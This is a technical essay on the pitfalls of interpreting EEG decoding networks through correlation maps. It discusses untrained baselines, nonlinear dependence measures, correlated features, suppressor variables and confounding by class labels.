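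The subtraction is much better at showing what training added to the filters than at showing what the network does not need. A clear difference, if it is larger than the variation between random networks, is evidence that training changed how the filters respond. A difference near zero is possible both for a component the network does not use and for one it depends on completely. The EEG maps have the same limit. Alpha rhythms are strong in many recordings, and the outputs of random filters may correlate closely with them, so the difference maps could understate alpha compared with gamma and do not rank the bands by importance.

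### More information or a different arrangement

Schirrmeister and colleagues wrote that if the correlations deviate systematically from those of an untrained network, the trained network's representations "contain more information about these features than before training". The correlation map does not establish this claim about what the representations encode.

The network calculates every output from the recording, so no layer can contain more information about band power than the recording does. Training might make a layer lose less of that information than random weights would, and then the claim would be true. But training can also raise the correlations by rearranging information that was already there.

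In a hypothetical layer with two filters, p is alpha power and q is an independent quantity with the same variance. Before training, the filters output p + 3q and p − 3q. Each output has a correlation of 1/√10 with p, so the average is about 0.32. After training, both filters output p, and the average is 1. The layer has not gained information about alpha power, because the two untrained outputs add up to 2p, which is enough to recover p exactly. The layer now contains less information overall because it no longer carries q.

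Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, give a general reason to distrust single units as a measure of what a layer contains. Mixing a layer's outputs by any invertible matrix and building the inverse into the next layer's weights leaves the network's result unchanged, but may completely change how the individual outputs correlate with a feature. They therefore fitted weighted sums over whole layers instead of matching single units of a network with single recording channels in the brain.

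A weaker form of the 2017 claim has some merit. Each new layer begins with a weighted sum, so it can immediately use a quantity that varies linearly with the previous layer's outputs, while one that requires a complicated calculation may need several more layers. If training raises the correlations, band power has become easier to read from individual filters. This may help the later layers, but it does not mean that the outputs contain more information about band power.

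One can test whether training makes a quantity easier to recover from a layer as a whole by fitting the same kind of readout to the trained and the untrained layer and comparing the two on new data. Ahmed and colleagues did this with six speech-recognition networks, although their target was not a hand-designed feature. They used each layer's outputs to predict the number of nerve impulses, in 50-millisecond steps, in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys hearing the same sounds. When they reset the networks to random weights and repeated the fit, the predictions were worse.

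*Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli, 2026) illustrates how much the arrangement of a layer's outputs can vary between networks that perform equally well. The study compared networks that filter over time and over electrodes in two separate steps with networks that do both in one. The two designs were equally accurate, and the study found no difference between them in the importance of spectral features, which were band power over whole trials in five bands between 8 and 32 Hz.

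Yet when Dixen and colleagues compared the output patterns that the networks produced for the same trials, they found that the two designs arranged their outputs very differently. Evidently, networks can give similar results on spectral features despite quite different internal arrangements. Because these comparisons included only trained networks, they do not show how much of the band power a random layer would have preserved.

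### How many random networks a baseline needs

The map from an untrained network changes with each random draw of its weights. Both Schirrmeister and colleagues and Linaro and colleagues describe the baseline as a single untrained network. In the EEG study, averaging over fourteen subjects would also average over fourteen draws if each subject's network had its own starting weights, but a single subject's profile still depends on one draw. The power grid curve compares one trained network with one untrained network.

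Having many filters helps less than one might think. If a layer has F filters, the variance of its average absolute correlation across random networks is roughly

τ² + σ²/F.

Here σ is the variation among filters of the same network, and τ is the variation they share because they receive their input from the same random earlier layers. Adding filters reduces only the σ term. With illustrative values of 64 filters, a σ of 0.2 and a τ of 0.05, the standard deviation is √(0.0025 + 0.000625), or about 0.056. A baseline from one network would then be uncertain by about ±0.11. Reducing this to ±0.02 would take about thirty networks.

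The number of networks needed also depends on the question. To show that one trained network lies outside the range of random ones, a researcher can rank it among them. With 19 random networks, the chance that the trained one ranks highest by luck is 1 in 20, and with 99 it is 1 in 100. For a map with 60 bands, the comparison has to use each network's highest value across all bands, because otherwise some band will probably stand out by chance. A claim about what training does in general requires more than one trained network. The best design is then to train several networks from different starting weights and subtract each network's map before training from its map after training, which also removes whatever the trained network has kept from its initial weights.

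Drawing more sets of random weights doesn't help if the untrained networks are a poor match in other ways. In the power-grid network, the overall size of the random weights makes no difference, because multiplying them all by a positive constant only rescales the outputs, assuming that the layers start without added constants. The size does matter with exponential linear units, which treat very small positive and negative values almost alike. An untrained network with small weights therefore hardly responds to power, and its baseline will be too low. The deep EEG network also uses batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each convolution to a standard size before the exponential linear unit. When the network is run on new data, common software does this using averages collected during training. An untrained network has no such averages, so its outputs are left as they are. Running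 some recordings through the untrained network first, to collect the averages without changing the weights, makes the two networks comparable.

A later paper, *A medium‐weight deep convolutional neural network‐based approach for onset epileptic seizures classification* (Nemati and Meshgini, 2022), presents correlation maps for one patient to indicate which features its seizure detector uses, but describes no untrained network for comparison. The method splits the EEG into frequency bands with a wavelet transform before classification. Random filters may well correlate with the amplitude in bands that have already been separated, so a map of the trained network alone can't show that the network learned to extract those bands.

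## Which computations a linear correlation can detect

The size of a correlation depends both on how closely a filter's output follows band power and on the shape of the function that links the two. The effect of that shape can be calculated by hand for units whose function is known exactly. Let x be the value of a band-pass-filtered signal at one instant, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The feature is x², the power at that instant, and the unit outputs some function g(x).

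### Correlations for known functions

The mean of x² is 1 and the mean of x⁴ is 3, so x² has a variance of 3 − 1 = 2. For a standard normal variable, integration by parts gives a simple rule for the covariance:

Cov(g(x), x²) = mean of x · g′(x)

Here g′ is the slope of g. Dividing by √2 and by the standard deviation of g(x) gives the correlation.

For a standard normal x, the covariance between x² and a unit's output g(x) is the mean of x · g′(x). For a linear unit, g(x) = x, so the covariance is the mean of x, which is 0. A rectified unit outputs max(x, 0), whose slope is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the covariance is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The output's variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341, so r = 0.399/(1.414 × 0.584), or about 0.48. For the absolute value, x · g′(x) = |x|, so the covariance is √(2/π), or 0.798. For log x², the slope is 2/x, so the covariance is 2. The standard deviation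 of log x² is π/√2, so r is exactly 2/π.

| Output g(x) | Mean of x · g′(x) | Standard deviation of g(x) | Correlation with x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential linear unit | 0.262 | 0.787 | 0.24 |
| max(x, 0) | 0.399 | 0.584 | 0.48 |
| log x² | 2 | 2.221 | 0.64 |
| \|x\| | 0.798 | 0.603 | 0.94 |
| x² | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |

The zero for the linear unit means that a filter can isolate the alpha band perfectly and still have no correlation with alpha power, because it outputs the alpha wave itself, whose positive and negative values cancel in the correlation. Squaring and averaging the outputs would give alpha power exactly, so a blank row in a correlation map doesn't show that a layer has lost the alpha rhythm. This matters most for early layers, which Hartmann and colleagues found to be more sensitive to phase than later ones.

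The unit at the other end of the table measures amplitude, but its correlation with power is 0.94, high enough that many readers would conclude that it measures power. The difference matters when a rhythm comes in bursts, because two windows with the same average amplitude can then differ in power.

The logarithm correlates less strongly with power than the absolute value does, although both are exact functions of power. Its coefficient is 0.64 rather than 1 only because the relationship is curved. A unit that mixed x² with some unrelated quantity could have the same coefficient, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the coefficient alone.

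The deep EEG network uses exponential linear units, whose output is x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. The correlation between their output and power depends on the size of the input, because small negative values pass almost unchanged. The correlation is only 0.03 when the input has a standard deviation of 0.1, rises to 0.38 when the standard deviation is 3, and approaches the rectified unit's 0.48 for very large inputs. Batch normalization standardizes the input just before this step, so the table's value of 0.24 is a natural reference.

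A higher correlation with power does not make an activation function better for decoding. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the exponential linear units in the deep network with rectified ones, accuracy fell significantly, and they had no clear explanation. This may be because a rectified unit outputs zero for every negative input, discarding half of the wave, whereas an exponential linear unit gives a different output for every input, so later layers can still use the negative half.

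### How averaging over a window changes the correlation

A correlation map shows how the filter output and the feature correlate after each is averaged over a window of time. If the signal's amplitude were constant and its samples were independent, averaging both over the same n samples would not change their correlation, because the covariance and both variances would shrink by a factor of n, which cancels.

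The amplitude of real rhythms varies over time, and averaging over longer windows then raises the correlation with power. Suppose the amplitude is constant within a window but is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 in different windows. For a rectified unit with mean pooling, the correlation with power is 0.51 for single samples, 0.72 for windows of ten independent samples and 0.94 for windows of a hundred. Longer windows average out the random differences between samples, so the correlation approaches that between amplitude and squared amplitude, which is 0.99 for these three values. It is therefore even harder in long windows to tell whether a unit computes power or amplitude. For a linear unit with mean pooling, the correlation is zero at every window length.

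Neighbouring EEG samples are far from independent, but for a steady wave the average rectified output also depends only on power. Over whole cycles of a wave with amplitude A, the average rectified output is A/π and the power is A²/2. The average is therefore proportional to the square root of power, even though each single output also depends on the phase.

If the network squares the filter output instead of rectifying it, mean pooling gives the power itself, and the correlation is 1. Schirrmeister and colleagues chose squaring for the shallow network for this reason, and they found that the network did worse with exponential linear units. The network takes the logarithm after pooling. When the amplitude is constant, the logarithm of the average of 75 independent squared samples has a correlation of 0.99 with that average, because the logarithm is nearly linear over the narrow range in which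 the average varies. Taking the logarithm of each sample before averaging would give a correlation of 0.64.

When power varies over a wide range, the curvature of the logarithm lowers the correlation between power and its logarithm. Suppose the natural logarithm of power follows a normal distribution across windows with a standard deviation of 1, so that power is often two or three times higher or lower than usual. The correlation is then 0.76. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.27. The same filter can therefore have quite different coefficients in two subjects whose alpha rhythms vary by different amounts, even though it computes the same function in both.

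With max pooling, even a linear filter's output correlates with power. The largest of three independent samples has a correlation of 0.46 with their average power. Applying an exponential linear unit before pooling, as the deep network does, gives about 0.48, twice the correlation for that unit without pooling. Pooling increases the correlation less in a real network because neighbouring outputs are not independent.

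### Unexplained variance in a network without noise

A neuron responds differently each time an animal hears the same sound. Even a perfect model of the neuron could not predict its individual responses exactly, so physiologists allow for this variation when they judge a correlation. A trained network gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so its correlations need no such allowance.

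Dropout and batch normalization can make a unit's output vary during training even when the recording is the same. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step, and batch normalization makes the output depend on the other examples in the batch. Neither effect occurs at test time. Dixen and colleagues, for example, switched off both when they recorded the outputs of their networks. The same recording then gives the same output every time, apart from negligible rounding differences. Electrical noise at the electrodes does not change this, because it is part of the recording from which both the unit's output and the feature are calculated.

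If a unit's output correlates with a feature at r = 0.3, a linear fit leaves 91% of the output's variance unexplained, all of it because the unit doesn't compute a linear function of the feature. The unit may compute a nonlinear function of the feature, respond to other properties of the signal, or use a slightly different version of the feature, with different weights within the window or a different mixture of electrodes.

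Correlations this low are common. Dixen and colleagues correlated the output of each of the 40 filters in their networks with band power at each electrode. The coefficients averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.20 for a dataset with 22 electrodes and 0.24 to 0.27 for one with three. For most pairs of filter and feature, a linear fit left over 90% of the variance unexplained. This may be partly because they measured band power over the whole trial, while each output covers only a part of it. They suggest a different reason, the number of electrodes whose signals the filters have to share.

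One can separate curvature from the other causes. *Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) gives the highest squared correlation with an output Y that any transformation of a feature X can reach:

η² = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output at a given value of the feature. The ratio η² is 1 only if the output is a function of the feature. The difference η² − r² is the share of the output's variance that a curve explains beyond a straight line, and 1 − η² is the share that no function of this feature can explain.

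For log x², r² is 0.41 and η² is 1, so r² falls short of 1 only because the relationship with x² is curved. For the rectified unit, r² is 0.23 and η² is 0.27. The other 73% of its variance depends on the sign of x, which x² does not contain. The two units have similar correlation coefficients, 0.64 and 0.48, even though x² fully determines the output of the first and explains only about a quarter of the variance in the second. For the linear unit, r² and η² are both 0.

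### Alternatives to Pearson's coefficient

The most direct alternative is to plot a response curve by sorting the windows by alpha power, dividing them into, say, twenty bins of equal size, and plotting the mean output in each. If the output is a logarithm or square root of alpha power, the curve has that shape. The linear unit gives a flat line, but its outputs scatter more widely in the bins with high power, so the spread is worth plotting too. The variance between the bin means, divided by the total variance, estimates η².

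This estimate is too high when there are few windows, because bin means differ by chance. With B bins, n independent windows and no relationship, it averages (B − 1)/(n − 1). That is about 1% for 20 bins and 1,760 windows, which is negligible, but 39% if slow drifts leave only 50 independent stretches.

Rank correlation replaces each value by its position in the sorted list and then applies Pearson's formula. It equals 1 for any relationship that always rises, so both |x| and log x² have a rank correlation of 1 with x². But *A new coefficient of correlation* (Chatterjee, 2019) points out that neither Pearson's coefficient nor the usual rank correlations are effective for relationships that rise and fall, even without noise. For single outputs of an exponential linear unit, ranking reduces the correlation with x² from 0.24 to exactly 0, because the unit correlates with power only by compressing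 negative values, and ranking undoes the compression.

Distance correlation detects such symmetric relationships. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) defines it using two tables, one of the distances between every two feature values and one of the distances between every two outputs. From each entry, one subtracts its row and column means, then adds back the table's overall mean. The squared distance correlation is the correlation between the entries of the two resulting tables. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, Pearson's coefficient between x and x² is 0, while the distance correlation is 0.56.

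With unlimited data, the distance correlation is zero only if the two quantities are independent. Its size is harder to interpret as a measure of strength. Székely and colleagues prove that it reaches 1 in a sample only for a linear relationship, so an exact but curved relationship can give an intermediate value. It also has no sign, so *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) treats the direction of the relationship as undefined.

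Chatterjee proposed a coefficient, ξ, that reaches 1 in large samples only if one quantity is a function of the other. One sorts the n pairs by the feature and writes down the ranks r₁ to rₙ of the outputs in that order. If there are no ties,

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

If the output is a smooth function of the feature, windows with nearly equal feature values have nearly equal outputs, so the sum is small.

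The coefficient ξ is directional, so it can help distinguish whether a filter encodes a feature or computes it. For the linear unit, ξ is 1 for whether x² is a function of the output, because the output perfectly encodes power at that instant. It is only 0.25 for whether the output is a function of x², because the unit does not compute power. For |x|, ξ is 1 in both directions. ξ is less sensitive to smooth relationships in small samples, which is a drawback here because most plausible functions of band power are smooth.

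Testing a whole map can take a long time. In Chatterjee's timings with 10,000 pairs, a test based on distance correlation took 89 seconds, because it repeated the calculation for 200 random reorderings of the data. The test based on ξ took 0.011 seconds. One subject's fourth block has 76,800 combinations of filter, electrode and band, so at these speeds the tests would take 79 days with distance correlation and 14 minutes with ξ. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris, 2025) compares two approaches, one of which avoids the reorderings by using a formula based on the chi-square distribution. The standard versions of all these tests assume independent samples, but neighbouring EEG windows are not independent. It is safer to reorder whole trials and keep the samples within each trial in sequence.

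Mutual information measures how many bits one learns about the output from knowing the feature. It detects any kind of dependence, and applying a smooth, invertible function to either quantity does not change it. But in a network without noise it can be infinite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that if the input and the activation functions are continuous, the mutual information between the input and a whole layer's output is infinite, whatever the network has learned. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating it in such networks "problematic, if not futile".

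A single feature and unit can have finite mutual information, because the feature usually leaves part of the output undetermined. The mutual information is infinite only for units that compute a continuous function such as |x| and for the linear unit, since x determines x². Researchers often get a finite value by binning both quantities, but the value depends on the bins. For |x| and x², ten equally filled bins give 3.3 bits and a hundred give 6.6. For the linear unit, the values are 2.3 and 5.6, one bit less because x² lacks the sign of x.

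Measures designed to detect any pattern can also score high when the data only form groups. Chatterjee simulated two separate clouds of points in which the variables were unrelated within each cloud. The maximal information coefficient, which is the highest scaled mutual information across possible grids of bins, was 1.00, while ξ was 0.48. The outputs of trained networks often form such clouds. Goldfeld and colleagues found that inputs of the same class cluster together as training progresses.

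Held-out regression gives the most useful single number. It fits a flexible curve, such as a spline, to predict the output from the feature on some trials, then measures the share of variance the curve predicts on others. Chance patterns don't carry over to new trials, so they don't inflate the result as they do the binned estimate. The result can fall short of η² if the curve isn't flexible enough or there are too few data. The method also extends easily to several features. Like the response curve, it models only the average output, so it gives 0 for the linear unit. Detecting that such a unit carries information about power requires a distance correlation or a regression that predicts the feature from the output.

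It would be sensible to compute Pearson's coefficient and ξ for the whole correlation map, and to use response curves and held-out regression only for the filters one wants to make claims about.

### What it takes to show that a filter computes a feature

A high coefficient is consistent with a filter that computes band power, but to claim that the filter does so, a researcher has to specify both the feature and the function. The feature includes the frequency band, the electrodes and the weights within the window. The function matters because power, amplitude and the logarithm of power are different calculations that correlate highly with one another.

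The named function should then predict the filter's outputs on new trials almost exactly. This is a fair standard because the unit, unlike a neuron, has no noise. If the function predicts 60% of the variance, the output depends on the feature or on something related to it, and the other 40% is unexplained. Plotting the errors against other properties of the signal may show what the function leaves out. For example, the errors may grow with beta power or change with the phase of the alpha wave.

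Even an exact match on every recorded trial would not prove that a filter computes alpha power. If alpha and beta power always rose and fell in proportion across those trials, a filter that computed only beta power would also pass every test above.

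## Features that vary together, and the class label

Two frequency bands seldom vary in exact proportion, but even a partial correlation between them can make a filter's output correlate with features the filter doesn't compute. Suppose a filter's output is exactly the beta power in its receptive field, and alpha and beta power have a correlation of 0.6 across the recording. The output then has a correlation of 0.6 with alpha power too. Its correlation with any other feature likewise equals that feature's correlation with beta power. The correlation map can therefore show correlations throughout the filter's column, although the filter computes only one of the features.

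If a unit's output follows beta power less closely, its indirect correlations with other features shrink in proportion. For example, alpha and beta power might have a correlation of 0.6. A unit that has a correlation of 0.9 with beta power, and whose remaining variation is unrelated to alpha power, would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with alpha power. A researcher who measured only alpha power could easily mistake the unit for an imperfect alpha detector.

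### Why EEG features vary together

Power at neighbouring electrodes varies together because electrical currents from one patch of cortex spread through the head. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this spread at EEG frequencies as mainly an instantaneous blurring, in which the contributions of different brain areas add up at each electrode. One alpha source therefore raises alpha power at many electrodes, and a filter that responds to power at one of them will also correlate with power at the others.

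Different bands at the same electrode can also rise and fall together, because some changes affect the whole spectrum, such as when a loose electrode picks up more noise. If such a broadband change accounts for 60% of the variance in each of two bands, and the rest is independent, the bands have a correlation of 0.6.

Harmonics also link bands. The alpha rhythm over the motor cortex is often arch-shaped, and any repeating wave that isn't a pure sine wave has components at multiples of its basic frequency. When a 10 Hz rhythm of this shape grows, power at 20 Hz, in the beta band, grows too. A 20 Hz component with 30% of the 10 Hz component's amplitude has 9% of that component's power. Muscles in the forehead, jaw and neck also produce electrical activity over a wide range of frequencies, so clenching the jaw raises beta and gamma power together.

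Separate brain processes may be active at the same time, either because of how the brain works or because the experiment triggers them together. Haufe and colleagues point out that data analysis can't distinguish these two cases.

### Partial correlation and its limits

The usual way to correct for a shared feature is partial correlation. One predicts both series from the shared feature with a straight line, subtracts the predictions and correlates what remains. For an output y, alpha power a and beta power b, the result is

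r(y, a given b) = [r(y, a) − r(y, b) × r(a, b)] / √[(1 − r(y, b)²)(1 − r(a, b)²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation that y and a would have if beta power were their only link. For the unit with correlations of 0.9 with beta and 0.54 with alpha, the numerator is 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0, so the partial correlation with alpha is zero. The partial correlation with beta, controlling for alpha, is 0.576/0.673, or about 0.86, so the method correctly identifies beta power.

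The formula is undefined for a unit whose output equals beta power exactly. Subtracting the prediction from the output leaves zero, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. An imperfect fit causes more serious problems.

The researcher may not have measured the feature that matters. Suppose a unit computes power between 40 and 60 Hz, which lies between the beta and gamma bands of the 2017 study. Because of muscle activity, its output correlates at 0.7 with beta power and 0.8 with gamma power. If the two bands are related only through muscle activity, they correlate at 0.56 with each other. The partial correlations are then 0.51 for beta and 0.69 for gamma, although the unit computes neither band's power.

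Measurement error has a similar effect, and it doesn't have to come from noise. The hand-designed feature gives every sample in the window equal weight and describes one electrode, while the unit may favour the middle of the window and mix several electrodes. Suppose the unit exactly computes its own version of beta power, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the researcher's version and 0.6 with alpha power. If the mismatch is unrelated to alpha, the researcher's version has a correlation of 0.48 with alpha. The partial correlation between the output and alpha power is then

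(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.48) / √[(1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.23)] ≈ 0.41

when it should be zero. Such mismatches are likely in a deep network, so a partial correlation that stays above zero is weak evidence that the unit computes the feature.

When two features are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a multiple of the other, small differences in their correlations with a unit can decide the result. If alpha and beta power have a correlation of 0.98, and the unit's correlation with beta is 0.9, then a correlation of 0.882 between the unit and alpha gives a partial correlation of zero, controlling for beta. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.21. Regression on many features has the same problem.

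### A unit that depends on a channel without correlating with it

The opposite error also occurs. Haufe and colleagues give a simple example with two channels. One records a signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

A unit that subtracts x₂ from x₁ outputs the signal s. If s and the disturbance are unrelated, the output has zero correlation with x₂, even though the unit gives both channels equally large weights.

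Suppose the disturbance has nine times the variance of the signal. Without x₂, the unit would output s + d, and its correlation with the signal would fall from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32. The correct output, s, also has a correlation of only 0.32 with x₁. The unit needs both channels to recover the signal perfectly, but a table of correlations would show only a weak link to x₁ and none to x₂. The same problem arises with band power if s and d are oscillations in the same band whose strengths vary independently.

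Partial correlation does reveal the link to x₂. Given x₁, the partial correlation between the output and x₂ is −1, because when x₁ is fixed, a larger disturbance means a smaller signal. But this doesn't prove that the unit subtracts anything. Suppose a third electrode records s alone and another unit copies it. The two units have identical outputs throughout the recording, so the copying unit's output also has a partial correlation of −1 with x₂, even though that unit doesn't use x₂.

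Here x₁ is a collider, a quantity with two separate causes. Holding a collider fixed makes its causes appear related even if they are independent. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls this bias and the role of channels such as x₂ "two sides of the same coin". No statistic calculated only from the recorded inputs and outputs can distinguish the subtracting unit from the copying one, but changing only x₂ would distinguish them.

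Haufe and colleagues also show that the uninformative channel can have the larger weight. In their second example, the mean of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ has the same mean in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, with a covariance of −0.30. In their simulated data, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The best linear classifier used x₁ + 2x₂, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The class means are as far apart in this sum as in x₁, but its noise variance is only 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42. The sum's covariance with x₂ is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.

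### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between filters and patterns to avoid misreading such weights. The filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels, here (1, 2). The pattern is how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel, here proportional to (1, 0). A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and its weights don't show which of the two a channel is used for.

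For one linear output, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the output, divided by the output's variance. A correlation map is therefore much closer to a pattern than to a filter. It shows which features vary with what the filter extracts, but it can leave out features that the filter uses to cancel noise.

The difference is large in real EEG. Haufe and colleagues analysed a 59-electrode recording of a subject who sat with closed eyes in a parked car, and extracted five components with strong alpha rhythms. They compared each component's filter and pattern with the voltages that a single source in the brain would produce on the scalp. The best-matching source gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. All five filters had their largest weights near the centre of the head, although some components came from the back.

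Using correlation instead of covariance can also understate a signal where there is a strong disturbance. In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues placed a class-related signal in two corners of a grid and a strong disturbance in one of those corners. The signal was equally strong in both, but its correlation with the class label was much lower in the corner with the disturbance. Across 100 simulated datasets, the correlation with the true pattern was at least 0.96 for the covariances with the label, 0.87 for the correlations with the label, and between 0.44 and 0.76 for the classifiers' weights.

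A correlation map can understate a signal wherever other activity is strong. A large artefact that is only slightly related to the output can dominate a covariance map. Plotting both makes sense for recordings with strong muscle activity.

### Suppressor variables in explanation methods

Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. It carries no information about the target by itself but improves the prediction when combined with other variables. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

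Many explanation methods score each input's importance to a model's output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list several popular methods that give suppressors non-zero scores, including Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives such scores analytically for a two-dimensional problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect in practice as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

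Whether a high score for a suppressor is a mistake depends on the question. A high score for age would mislead a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate the disease. The score is correct, however, if the question is which inputs the model's output depends on, because age is one of them.

In the two-channel example, a stronger heartbeat changes both channels equally and leaves the output the same, but changing only the recorded value of x₂ does change the output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. A claim that a model's output depends on a feature should at least state whether the other channels change along with that feature.

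The EEG network may contain suppressors too. When Schirrmeister and colleagues increased the alpha amplitude on the right side of the head, the network's score for a right-hand movement rose. They warned that the network might be reducing noise common to both sides, so the rise doesn't mean that alpha power on the right side increases during right-hand movements. They cited the earlier work on filters and patterns for an explanation.

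Patterns are harder to define for nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two independent signals and a disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the model has to compute (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Methods based on the local slope of this function generally give x₃ a non-zero score. PatternLocal, the method Gjølbye and colleagues propose, approximates the model by a linear function near one input and calculates the covariance of each channel with that function's output over nearby data. The contributions to x₃ then cancel, so its score is zero. An ordinary correlation over the whole recording would miss both the informative channels and the suppressor, because the product s₁s₂ is uncorrelated with each of the three channels.

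*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests another remedy, whitening the inputs beforehand to remove their correlations. This creates a new difficulty for a correlation map, because a whitened input can be a mixture that no longer corresponds to one electrode. In the two-channel example with equal variances, the standard symmetric form of whitening replaces x₂ with a mixture proportional to 2d − s, and the output has a correlation of −0.45 with this mixture.

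Importance scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the uneven set relied on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

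Five explanation methods still gave the watermarked area high scores in all three cases. The watermark's presence in a test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variance in these scores, while its dependence on the class in training accounted for at most 3%. The outputs of untrained EEG networks similarly tend to correlate with the strongest frequency bands. In both examples, a strong feature can score highly even if the network learned nothing about it.

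### The class label as a common cause

In a decoding experiment, the class label is another source of shared variation, because it records which instruction the subject followed. The instruction changes many signals at once: alpha power falls over the motor cortex, gamma power rises, muscles tense, and the eyes may follow the arrow on the screen. Any filter output that differs between the classes will usually correlate with all of these signals.

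With two classes, if the output and the feature are unrelated within each class, their overall correlation is the product of their correlations with the label. If the output has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and the feature has a correlation of 0.4, their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The rule is exact because a straight line can always pass through two class means.

This could explain why the maps from the last block of the EEG network resembled the maps of band power against movement class. Suppose a unit's correlation with the label is 0.9, and the label's correlations with alpha power at three electrodes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the unit and alpha power are related only through the label, the unit's correlations with alpha power are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.09, which is the power–class map scaled by 0.9. The network could have recognised the movement from something other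 than alpha power and still produced this map.

*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* reports that visual cues biased deep-learning classifiers of imagined movement but not standard ones. In the High-Gamma Dataset, the direction of the on-screen arrow indicated the class for the whole trial. A network that recognised only the brain's response to the arrow would still have outputs that correlate with alpha power over the motor cortex, because both vary with the class.

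To guard against networks relying on eye movements, which produce most of their power at low frequencies, Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained networks on recordings without the frequencies below 4 Hz. The deep network's accuracy on this dataset fell only from 92.5% to 91.4%. It therefore did not need slow eye signals for most of its accuracy, but the test doesn't rule out that it used visual responses at higher frequencies.

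### The 2017 check against the class labels

Schirrmeister and colleagues recognised that a unit might correlate with band power only because its output encodes the class, so they correlated each layer's outputs directly with the four class labels, coded as in the power–class maps. They calculated the mean absolute correlation over all filters and classes. They also took the highest absolute correlation that any filter reached for each class and averaged these four values. They calculated both measures for the trained and untrained networks, along with the difference between the trained and untrained values.

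The correlations rose almost linearly with depth, but the two summaries have different scales. With four equally common classes, a filter that perfectly identified one class would have a correlation of 1 with that label and −1/3 with each of the others, so its mean absolute correlation would be 0.5. The highest value can reach 1, but it tends to grow by chance in layers with more filters.

The check confirms that later outputs follow the labels more closely, so the labels could produce correlations between those outputs and band power. It doesn't show how much the labels contribute to the correlations. The increase in these correlations from block to block is therefore weak evidence that the network extracts power more accurately in later blocks.

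The check could be more informative in the early blocks. If a filter's output had a correlation of only 0.1 with a two-class label, and alpha power had a correlation of 0.4 with the same label, the label alone would account for a correlation of 0.04 between the filter's output and alpha power. A much larger correlation would need another explanation. Making this comparison for each filter would have shown how much of the map the label could explain, which averages over a whole layer can't show.

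### Correlations within a class

A more direct test is to remove the effect of the label. One subtracts the mean of each class from both the output and the feature, then correlates what remains. For two classes, this gives the partial correlation with the label as the shared variable. If the output and the feature have an overall correlation of 0.5, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the label, the result is

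(0.5 − 0.24) / √[(1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.16)] ≈ 0.35

The label therefore can't be the only link between them. Plotting each class separately can also reveal a relationship that exists only in some classes.

Conditioning on the class would also make the network's maps easier to distinguish from the power–class maps. Gjølbye and colleagues make a related argument. They base PatternLocal on a model's output and not on the true label because using the label would explain the task instead of the model. An ordinary correlation map has much the same problem in the last block, where outputs and labels nearly coincide. Variation within a class could show whether an output follows power or only the label.

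If the correlation within each class is zero, the network may still use the feature. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when alpha power is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, and alpha power is below the threshold in every movement trial and above it in every rest trial. The output is then constant within each class and can't correlate with anything there, although the unit computes it from alpha power alone. Late layers are particularly likely to behave like this, because training pushes them toward producing the same output for every trial of a class.

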